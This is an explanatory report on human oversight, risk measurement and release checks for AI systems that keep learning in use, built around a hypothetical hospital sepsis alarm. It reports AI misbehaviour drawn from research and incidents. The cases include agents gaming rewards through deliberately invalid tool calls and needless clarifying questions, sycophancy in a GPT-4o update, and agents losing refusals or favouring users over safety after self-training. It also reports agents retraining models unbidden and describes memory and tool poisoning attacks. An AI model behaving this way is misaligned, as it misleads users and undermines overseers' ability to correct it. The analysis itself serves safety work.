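# Overseeing AI Systems That Learn in Use: Human Control, Continuous Risk Measurement and Explainable Decisions

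## What is a self-learning AI system, and what does it mean to oversee one in operation?

A self-learning AI system keeps updating itself from what it encounters, so its behaviour changes while people are using it. With many other AI products, developers train, test and release a model that then stays the same until the next release. As a self-learning system changes, the tests its developers ran before release become less and less reliable as a guide to its behaviour. Overseeing it in operation means controlling it, measuring how dangerous it is and keeping its decisions explainable as it changes.

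Suppose a hospital installs an alarm program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Every hour, the program uses each patient's heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate the probability that the patient is developing sepsis, and it alerts a nurse when the estimate passes a threshold. The hospital treats about 1,000 patients a week, of whom 20 develop sepsis. Every Sunday night the program compares its estimates with what happened to the patients and adjusts itself, so the version that runs on Monday is slightly different from the one that ran the week before.

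A locked model does not change between releases, so the same model processes every input during that time. Under periodic retraining, developers fit a new model to fresh data at intervals and release it as a new version, which stays locked until the next one replaces it. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes nightly retraining of a model that predicts how fast AI training jobs will run on different hardware in a large computing fleet. Each run uses the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 job attempts, and holds back the most recent day to measure accuracy. When the run finishes, it saves the new model as a versioned file that nobody can alter, then points the production machines to it. People can look up which model made an earlier prediction for as long as the company keeps the file.

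A system that learns in use has no series of releases, because it keeps learning while in service. One example is virtual metrology in chip factories, which estimates a silicon wafer's quality from process data instead of measuring the wafer itself. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) covers estimators that adjust their parameters each time a new observation arrives.

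The line between periodic retraining and learning in use is blurry. A nightly retraining job that nobody watches poses nearly the same problem for an overseer as a system that learns continuously. The sepsis alarm is also a borderline case. It counts as self-learning because it changes itself based on its own patients' outcomes without anyone deciding whether to release the new version. If someone at the hospital made that decision every Sunday, the alarm would be closer to periodic retraining.

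### What changes, and by what rule

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists four parts of an agent that learning can change. An agent here is a program in which a language model carries out tasks step by step, often using other software, but the list also applies to other self-learning systems.

| Part | What an update changes | Example tested by Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
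| Weights | The numbers inside the model that training sets | Absolute-Zero: one model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them and trains on the results |
| Memory | Stored experience that the system consults in new cases | SE-Agent: distils strategies from past coding attempts and reuses them |
| Tools | The programs the system can call | Agents on the pattern of Alita: write tools during a task and package them for later tasks |
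| Workflow | The order of steps, or the division of work among several agents | AFlow: searches through workflows written as code, guided by how well each one runs |

People most easily overlook memory, which lets a system learn a good deal without any change to its weights. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) studies a language model that answers questions about databases. The experimenters kept the model fixed and let the system record definitions and conventions from questions whose outcomes they had verified. From 20 questions about a database of card games, it stored seven definitions of metrics and 44 preferences, including the exact comma-separated format the database uses to list several platforms. A system can therefore change even if its supplier keeps a promise never to retrain the model.

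Shao and colleagues write the learning step as a rule:

θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ (theta) is the current system, including all four parts, τ (tau) is the record of what the system encountered and did during a task, r is the feedback it received, and f is the learning procedure. The procedure takes the current system, the record of its latest task and the feedback on that task, and produces θ', the system that handles the next task. The feedback may come from outside or from the agent's own criticism of its work. For the sepsis alarm, θ is a set of weights, τ is a week of readings, estimates and alerts, r is the diagnoses that doctors recorded, and f is the learning procedure that runs on Sunday night.

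Each time the rule updates the alarm, it starts from the result of the previous update. After a year, the alarm depends on 52 weeks of one hospital's patients and the order in which they arrived. Two hospitals that installed identical copies on the same day now have different alarms, and testing one gives only limited evidence about the other.

In this formalism, the designer chooses the learning procedure, f, to maximise total utility over a run of tasks. Shao and colleagues note that utility is typically a function of the agent's performance. Safety is included only if someone writes it into the utility or the procedure, or imposes it from outside. They found that safety can erode through any of the four parts. They call such agents "self-evolving", and "self-evolving behaviour" is also a legal term.

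Learning is different from autonomy, the freedom to act without a person's approval, though people often confuse the two. The wafer estimator learns continuously but only produces estimates. The robot in *ReSkill* (2026) acts on its own and does not learn once deployed. During development, a coding agent wrote and revised the robot's programs, using 24,699 recorded model calls over 281 sessions. By the sixth round of revision, the program for putting tools into a box succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts. In later rounds, the agent added steps to check each tool's position and tilt after release and to pick it up again if it was badly placed. The developers then froze the programs, and the deployed robot makes no calls to the coding agent.

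The sepsis alarm is closer to the wafer estimator because it alerts a nurse but does not treat patients. A system's autonomy mostly determines how much time an overseer has to step in before an output causes harm, while its learning determines how long the evidence gathered about it remains valid.

### Why let a system learn in use

A locked model would be the obvious choice if the conditions it was trained for did not change. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes two ways they do change for a language model that turns operators' requests into settings for computing resources. New kinds of request appear while the old ones stay in use, and prices, capacities and workloads drift, so the best setting for an unchanged request changes. The paper also argues that occasional full retraining is a poor answer, because each training example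 is expensive to produce, so new data arrive slowly, and retraining on everything at every update would exceed the platform's budget. Both kinds of change can also occur in a hospital, for example when it opens a ward for a new group of patients, or when its laboratory replaces an analyser and the readings shift.

Predictive maintenance means forecasting when a machine will need repair, so that staff can act before it fails. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Whenever a new configuration enters production, the forecasting model has to learn it without "forgetting", or getting worse at the earlier ones. Keeping all the sensor data and retraining from scratch is often infeasible because the machines produce so much of it. Continual learning methods, which take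 in new data while protecting what the model has already learned, predicted better than the alternatives and lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40%.

The alternatives behind the 40% figure included fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data), domain adaptation (adjusting a model built for one set of conditions to another), online learning, and a separate model for each configuration. Most of these are themselves ways of keeping up with new data, so the figure largely reflects the gain from learning well over learning less well. It doesn't show how much a factory would lose by using a model that never changes. Online learning, which updates a model on each new observation, was among the methods that performed worse, which suggests that such updating is not enough by itself.

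*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares learning and frozen versions of a monitor that watches a robot at work and raises an alarm when it seems about to fail. On one set of simulated tasks, the learning monitor gave early warning in 48% of failing attempts, against 39% for the frozen one, and it flagged more failures early on four of five test suites. The gain is modest, and the analysis was exploratory. The learning monitor also raised false alarms in 19–37% of successful attempts when several changes hit the robot at once, compared with 8–9% otherwise. The choice of learning rule made a far bigger difference than the choice to learn. A version that adjusted its alarm threshold after every attempt caught 29% of failures by the end of the attempt, while one that adjusted only after successes caught 94%.

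Leaving a system unchanged can be much worse than that, however. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a comparison of policies for when to retrain, includes two data streams on which a cost rule stopped retraining almost entirely, and accuracy fell to 42.5% and 25.4%. Some form of updating is clearly worthwhile when conditions change that much. It is less clear whether the system should update itself while in use, since frequent, well-tested releases might bring much of the same benefit and are a realistic option for a hospital.

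### Oversight during operation

"In-processing" oversight means that people control, measure or explain the system while it is operating. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, likewise describes human oversight as monitoring and intervening "typically at runtime". One of the seminar's speakers, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, distinguished run time from inspection time and from design time, when developers decide what an overseer will be able to do.

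The literature on algorithmic fairness uses these terms differently. There, pre-processing means correcting the data before training, in-processing means changing the training procedure, and post-processing means adjusting the outputs. With a locked model, in-processing in that sense happens before in-processing in ours, because training ends before operation begins. With a system that learns in use, the two happen in the same period. This is awkward in practice, because a nurse who responds to an alert and prevents sepsis also changes the outcome from which the alarm will learn on Sunday.

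In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use a definition developed out of the same seminar, which describes human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

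This definition is fairly demanding. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the job to someone and trained them for it, so a nurse who happens to notice a strange alert is not enough. An overseer also needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its effect on harm, so a doctor who signs off every output but prevents no harm is not an effective overseer, even if the hospital carefully documents each signature.

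They divide the work into at least three layers:

- In real-time oversight, people watch individual outputs and halt, change or override them before harm occurs. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-written report on one patient. For the sepsis alarm it would be the nurse or doctor at the bedside.
- Systemic oversight looks at many cases over days or weeks, and its interventions are larger: recalibrating, redesigning or retraining the system, or changing how staff work with it. At the hospital, a clinical safety officer and a data scientist might share this job.
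- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer might read patient reports and order retraining on the strength of them.

One person can hold several of these roles. In a single shift, a doctor may use the alarm, override it and report a suspicious pattern to the safety officer. In automated insulin delivery for diabetes, another case Gaube and colleagues examine, the real-time overseer is usually the patient.

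Self-learning disrupts the systemic layer most. In this scheme, an overseer retrains a system after seeing a reason to, but the sepsis alarm retrains itself every Sunday regardless. The safety officer therefore has to monitor retraining instead of deciding when it happens, and now needs the power to refuse, delay or undo an update. The problem at the bedside is subtler. Nurses learned when the alarm tends to be wrong by working with earlier versions, so their judgment may not fit the current one.

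### Risk, metrics and explanations

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. To put a number on it, someone must first choose a loss, a score for how bad each outcome is. The risk is then the expected loss:

R = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each L its loss. Suppose the hospital assigns a loss of 100 to a missed case of sepsis, 1 to a false alarm and 0 to everything else. In one week the alarm misses 4 cases and raises 60 false alarms among 1,000 patients, so the risk per patient is 0.004 × 100 + 0.060 × 1 = 0.46. Some updates later it misses 5 cases and raises 30 false alarms, and the risk is 0.005 × 100 + 0.030 × 1 = 0.53. Accuracy has gone up, from 93.6% to 96.5%, and risk has gone up by 15%. (Whether one extra missed case is more than chance is a further question.)

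The result depends on the chosen loss. If the hospital had scored a missed case at 20, the measured risk would have fallen from 0.14 to 0.13 over the same two weeks. This is a good reason to settle the scores before the alarm goes live, when nobody yet knows which choice will make it look best.

A metric is a quantity that people compute by a fixed rule from records of the system. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) reports one for a chatbot that has answered maintenance questions on a Bosch production line for eight months. Of 10,664 answers, users flagged 529, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 of these were wrong. The confirmed error rate is therefore 3.75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.41–4.13%. The interval accounts only for chance variation. The count leaves out wrong answers that no user flagged, so the rate is better read as a lower bound on the true error rate.

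By itself a metric controls nothing. It needs a limit, and an action that follows when the system crosses the limit. All three appear together in the work of de Menezes Rebello (2026), in *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, on a plant that separates gases. The plant's optimiser relies on a neural network, and a running indicator determines when to retrain it:

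I(n) = Σ max(0, (r − y(i)) / r)

Here r is the performance the plant reached after its last optimisation, y(i) is the measured performance in cycle i, and the sum runs over the cycles up to the present one, n. Only shortfalls add to the indicator. If r is 100 and the next four readings are 98, 101, 95 and 96, the indicator rises to 0.02, stays at 0.02, then rises to 0.07 and 0.11. With a limit of 0.10, retraining starts after the fourth cycle. If the operators instead waited until the plant violated a constraint, it would run outside its specification while they gathered data for retraining. For the sepsis alarm, by contrast, the sensible response to a crossed limit would often be to suspend learning until somebody has found the cause.

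An explanation describes why the system produced a particular output, in a form that a particular person can use. The nurse wants to know whether to trust an alert, and the safety officer wants to know why the alarm missed a case. Feature attribution, a common form of explanation, assigns each input a share of the output, showing how much of the estimate came from blood pressure and how much from temperature. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, there would have been no alert if the blood pressure had been slightly higher.

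At the hospital, control starts with the nurse, who can override an alert. It also includes a shield, a separate component that enforces a stated safety rule regardless of what the model has learned. Here, the shield would sound the alarm whenever blood pressure falls below a set value. The safety officer can restore last week's version of the model, or switch the alarm off and have the ward score patients by hand again. Measurement means counting missed cases and false alarms every week and comparing the counts with limits the hospital set in advance. The counts lag because doctors may take days to settle a diagnosis.

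Explainability depends on record-keeping. The hospital has to store the readings, the estimate and the model version for every hour, including the hours when the alarm did not sound. If a family asks in March why there was no alert on a night in January, the alarm will have updated itself eight or nine times since then. Running January's readings through March's model would explain a decision that the alarm never made.

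## What goes wrong when a system keeps learning in use?

A learning system can become less safe even when its learning procedure works as designed. New training can weaken safe behaviour, the system's outputs can spoil the data it learns from, outsiders can tamper with that data, and users can reward the wrong behaviour.

### Forgetting to refuse

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights. Training on new tasks shifts the weights towards values that suit those tasks, and unless the designers add some protection, it does nothing to preserve earlier behaviour. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is especially vulnerable. If none of the new tasks calls for a refusal, training doesn't reward this tendency, and each update may weaken it a little.

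Shao and colleagues ran the same safety tests on models before and after self-training. Every model that trained on data it had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual in two runs of 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps. SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises the kinds of task it recently failed, at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. After self-training, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Some of the models were "base" models, which have had little safety training, so the decline may differ in size in a finished commercial assistant.

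Memory alone can have a similar effect. The coding agent SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on a standard set of software bugs for three rounds and stored the strategies it drew from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code, first without the stored strategies and then with them in its prompt. In a third test, they added a reminder to treat the strategies as references and decide independently.

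| | Without memory | With memory | With memory and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

All three tests used the same weights. With memory, a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. The reminder restored a little over a quarter of the lost refusals.

This result came from one agent on one set of requests, and a longer prompt alone can change how a model behaves. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed both objections in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven language models memories drawn only from harmless web and household tasks. The attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks, by roughly 2 to 14 percentage points. On a test of harmful browser tasks, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude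 Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. As a control, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, compared with 51% when it used memories it had collected as it worked, so the increase came from the content of the memories rather than their length.

Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The memories mostly contained instructions for completing tasks, such as opening a container and placing something in it, with no advice on when to stop. In 18–39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the cause was less worrying. The memory mainly helped the model format its commands properly, so it completed a harmful task that it would previously have bungled. Part of the measured decline in safety therefore reflects greater competence and is only weak evidence of reduced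 caution. Storing memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.

A system with limited memory has to choose what to keep, and it can lose a safety rule this way too. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that choosing memories by how much they help complete tasks works against safety memories. A note such as "never delete the backup" rarely helps to finish a job, so it scores badly and the system eventually deletes it. Later versions then have no record of the rule.

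Tools and workflows showed the same weakness in experiments by Shao and colleagues. In each of 25 two-part tests, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and was then given a riskier version of the job, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a file path crafted to reach system files. Averaged over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of these tests. In another experiment, an automatic search for a better coding workflow selected one that generates three answers and chooses among them. The choosing step preferred detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request can be the most harmful one. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% with this innocuous-looking workflow. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety, and this workflow is an example because the search had picked it for its coding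 score.

A system may even start learning when nobody designed it to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes controlled experiments in which maintenance agents retrained and replaced models without being instructed to.

### When a prevented case looks like a false alarm

The sepsis alarm's main problem is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. Researchers call a forecast that changes the outcome it predicts a "performative prediction". In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted to hospital, staff step in, and the patient stays well.

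Suppose ten patients a week show a particular pattern of readings, and four of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. The alarm correctly estimates their risk at 40%, which is above its 25% threshold, so it alerts a nurse.

1. Staff respond to all ten alerts, and early treatment prevents sepsis in two of the four patients.
2. The hospital's records now show ten alerts and two cases of sepsis. The other eight alerts count as false alarms, including the two that saved someone from sepsis.
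3. On Sunday night the alarm learns from these records that the pattern carries a risk of 20%.
4. On Monday the estimate is below the threshold and the alarm stays silent. Nobody treats these patients early, and four of them develop sepsis.
5. The following Sunday the alarm learns that the risk is 40% after all, and the alerts return.

This alarm learns from one week at a time, so it switches on and off. An alarm that started with a year of records from before its installation and weighted every week equally would take about three years to stop sounding. After that, its estimate would stay around 25%, and it would miss the pattern about one week in four. The loop corrects itself only when patients fall ill without a warning.

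This problem gets worse as treatment improves. If treatment always worked, the slower alarm would, by the same arithmetic, be silent for five weeks in eight once its estimate had fallen to the threshold. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which acting on a prediction always prevents the outcome, so the model can never appear correct. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) gives a mathematical counterexample in which a model of exactly the right form replaces a crude score that sorts patients into two risk groups. The better model can appear worse because doctors have already acted on the crude score.

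### How large the effect is in clinical models

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the loop with the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients. In one experiment, they divided the records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. To mimic doctors using the model during the next period, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a set share of the patients it had correctly flagged. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

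When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, retraining the model once lowered its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5. Specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which means false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors.

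This model gave more false alarms, while the sepsis alarm in the example became quieter. They differed because Vaid and colleagues reset the model's threshold after each retraining so that it would still catch 90% of deaths. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, so holding the catch rate at 90% meant accepting more false alarms. If a hospital left its threshold alone, the alarm would be more likely to go quiet.

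There are reasons to be careful with these figures. Performance stopped falling after two or three rounds of retraining. The simulation also assumed that neglect would kill 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged to be safe. Because survivors far outnumber deaths, this assumption could account for a good part of the damage at the setting where 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. Average specificity across all rounds supports this. It fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at that setting, and only a little further, to 0.41, when 50% of correct warnings prevented a death. Vaid and colleagues maintain, however, that retraining harms a model even when there is little or no neglect.

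The researchers tried giving the model an extra input that marked patients whose care it had already influenced, and they separately tried leaving those patients out of the training data. Neither repair fully restored performance. Both require a hospital to record which alerts staff acted on, and few of the later remedies are possible without that record.

The damage can spread to other models. Vaid and colleagues simulated a warning system for kidney injury that also prevented deaths that would have followed the injury. When half of the warnings worked, a new model for predicting death, trained on the resulting records, had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63. The new model's developers might not know that the earlier system had altered their data.

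Acting on a prediction can also cause the predicted outcome. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical rule that denies a form of artificial lung support to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates that one group has a 9% chance, so those patients go without the treatment and die. After retraining, the model estimates the group's chance at 0%.

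Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop on about 31,000 intensive-care stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death, they recorded the patient as having died. False alarms rose with each update, but someone monitoring only the AUC (another name for AUROC) would have missed the problem, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order and the AUC hardly changed. Updates that took a single step on the newest data did worst, and keeping the original training data in the updates slowed the damage. Inside the loop, a model trained on records from 1996–97 and never updated did better than one updated every year, although the updated model was clearly better when there was no loop.

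Adam and colleagues call their main scenario a worst case because it assumes doctors follow every prediction. In most of their tests, the feedback loop was considerably slower when doctors were sceptical of the predictions. Leaving every patient with a positive prediction out of the updates worked nearly as well as knowing exactly which records were false. Vaid and colleagues got worse results from a similar fix.

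All these numbers come from simulations, and the evidence from hospitals and clinics is thinner. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how the developers of a Scottish tool had to account for the problem when they prepared its fourth version, because family doctors could already see the third version's scores and act on them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports a related fault in a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, a hospital software supplier. The model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when researchers restricted the data to the time before anyone ordered a blood culture. It had largely learned to detect that clinicians already suspected sepsis. If such a model kept learning, its alerts could prompt tests that it would then treat as signs of sepsis.

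Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomised trials in which some units use a model and others do not, or models that predict what would happen under a specified treatment. Trials are slow, and a self-learning alarm may have changed by the time the results arrive. Models that account for treatment need good data on which patients received which treatments and why.

### Poisoned experience

A system that learns in use keeps taking in training data for as long as it runs, so anyone whose messages, files or cases it learns from could try to corrupt its training. With a locked model, an attacker has to reach the data before training ends.

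*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* explains how an attacker can corrupt an agent through its memory. The attacker supplies entries that look like ordinary experience, and the agent stores them, then later retrieves them for a similar task and acts on them. As the agent's behaviour adapts, the poisoned entries start to look normal, so a filter that rejects unusual entries becomes less useful. An attacker can also surround a safety memory with many near-copies, so that the system merges or deletes the original when it cleans up its memory. Researchers have done little direct testing of this second attack.

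The evidence about tools is firmer. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools for their own use. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When explicitly told to assess whether the project was safe, that model refused 69.0% of the time, but still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects.

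Poisoned experience can also do harm in tasks unrelated to the attack. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) sets out pairs of tasks to test for this. In one type of pair, the agent first meets an unsafe procedure under an everyday label such as "monitoring", then gets a task that calls for harmless monitoring. If it has stored the unsafe procedure under that label, the agent may reuse that procedure in the harmless task.

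### Learning from users' reactions at Cursor

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure in ways its designers did not want. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published unusually concrete examples from models that learn from live users.

Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

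0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does better by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. That was the intention. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28% more often, which works out to about the same number of accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions.

The arithmetic becomes a problem when a model can earn zero on a job it should attempt. Composer, Cursor's coding model, edits code and makes tool calls to read files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrained it in 2026. Cursor collected billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converted users' reactions into rewards, adjusted the weights, ran a set of tests and released the result. The cycle took about five hours.

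At first the team discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. On Tab's simplified scale, trying a task with a 10% chance of success scores −0.15 on average, while a discarded attempt scores 0. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it could avoid a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more, and without a change, its rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

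The method did bring some benefit. In comparisons run on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes hacks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

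### The GPT-4o update that users liked

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o is a test of that argument. The company began rolling it out on 24 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users' reactions had helped to train it, although GPT-4o was not strictly a self-learning system, because staff decided when to release each version.

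OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic.

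The checks before release failed in several ways:

- Standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- A small group of users tried the update in a live comparison and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on the list of things for them to look for.
- No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

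OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted.

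By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when measurements look good.

This gives some support to Cursor's argument, because within three days of the full release, live use had exposed a problem that weeks of tests could easily have kept missing. But users' ratings had also helped to cause the problem, and users in the trial had approved of the result. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The speed of updates also matters, because at Cursor's fastest pace, a fault that takes three days to recognise would pass through about 14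 more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before.

### Which hacks would users report?

Users are likely to complain about a hack that annoys them quickly and visibly, as broken tool calls probably do. Many other hacks don't annoy users this way, and needless clarifying questions may not either. A single question looks reasonable to the user who receives it. The pattern appears only in the total number of edits, and Cursor discovered it by monitoring that total.

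Some hacks please the user at someone else's expense, so the user has no reason to report them. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent with a memory and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

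They also gave leading models 40 hand-written sets of past experience in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Without memories, none of the models did anything unsafe in these tests. The researchers wrote the experiences to be tempting, so the result shows that models are susceptible but can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real use. The reminder to treat memories as references reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

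Users would miss other hacks because the harm comes late or is hard to see. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole might take months to cause trouble, and code that nobody rereads will stay in place and look like a success. Jackson and colleagues are right that improving the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want, but reward hacking is a problem because the reward may not capture it.

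Training the sepsis alarm on nurses' reactions would put the hospital in a worse position than Cursor. Nurses dislike false alarms, so they would give better ratings to an alarm that sounded less often, and there would be no ratings from the patients it missed to offset theirs.

### Faults that remain after someone finds them

A fault can continue after someone notices it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose programs a language model repeatedly rewrote to make them more efficient. One safe program checked permission before every protected action. A more efficient version stored the answer and checked again only when the user's access token changed, and it passed every test. After the service began letting people delegate permissions to one another, someone could withdraw a permission without changing the token, and the more efficient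 program would keep acting without authority.

The researchers introduced changes of this kind into 48 runs. A selection rule that relied on old test scores kept an unsafe program in 22 of them, although the archive always contained a correct one. When the researchers retested the archived programs under the new conditions, the rule chose a correct one in all 48 runs. Independent tests still found a few unsafe programs that the original tests had missed.

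Faults also persisted when conditions had not changed. Under one common rule, the current program stays in service if every proposed replacement fails its tests, even if the current program has failed too. This happened in 14 cases in a direct comparison. In all of them, keeping the current program left the fault running, while going back to the original program removed it. In the main experiment, the researchers separately tried two safeguards, which were fully testing every program and rolling back to an earlier version that passed current tests. With each safeguard, the final programs were fully correct and learning still cut running costs by over 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing.

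Returning to an old version is therefore safe only if that version passes today's tests. At the hospital, the tests may also be flawed. If prevented cases have been recorded as false alarms for months, last week's version of the alarm learned from the same faulty records as this week's, and a test against those records would favour whichever version raises fewer alarms.

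## How is it decided whether a learned change goes live?

The update check is the full set of tests and approvals that a learned change must pass before it affects real decisions. People can judge each update as it arrives, or agree in advance on the tests it must pass and let a program apply them. When updates arrive every few hours, only the second approach is practical, and most of the human judgement goes into designing the tests.

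### From new data to full release

A thorough check has six stages. For the sepsis alarm, the hospital might divide the work like this:

| Stage | What happens | What a program can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | New records wait before the alarm learns from them | Remove duplicates and impossible readings, flag odd sources | A data scientist rules on flagged records |
| Held-out tests | The new version runs on cases it did not learn from | Run the tests and reject any version that fails | The safety officer sets the limits beforehand |
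| Silent run | The new version scores current patients, but nurses do not see the results | List the patients on whom the two versions disagree | Doctors review the disagreements |
| Small share | One ward uses the new version | Switch back if harms cross a limit | The safety officer approves the start |
| Full release | All wards use it | Install it and record the version number | The safety officer and a senior doctor |
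| Saved version | The old version stays ready for a rollback | Restore it within minutes | The safety officer, or the senior nurse on duty in an emergency |

Quarantine gives doctors time to settle their diagnoses and gives staff a chance to notice tampering. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks manufacturers in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) what would stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting data. Quarantine also delays learning. If records wait two weeks, the newest data an alarm learns from is always two weeks old.

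If an update fails its tests, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not implement the update. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause outside the change plan. Retesting is reasonable after a broken data feed, for example, but a team that keeps finding reasons to retest will eventually pass by luck.

A silent run reveals practical faults that stored records can hide, such as readings that arrive late. But the feedback loop still affects the results, because cases that the live version's alerts prevented look like false alarms. Doctors therefore have to read the cases on which the versions disagree instead of just counting errors.

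In the small-share stage, staff act on the new version for the first time. If the ward has 100 patients a week and the new version harms 1 in 100, there is a 63% chance of at least one harm in the first week. This stage provides weak evidence of safety, but it limits how many people a bad version can reach.

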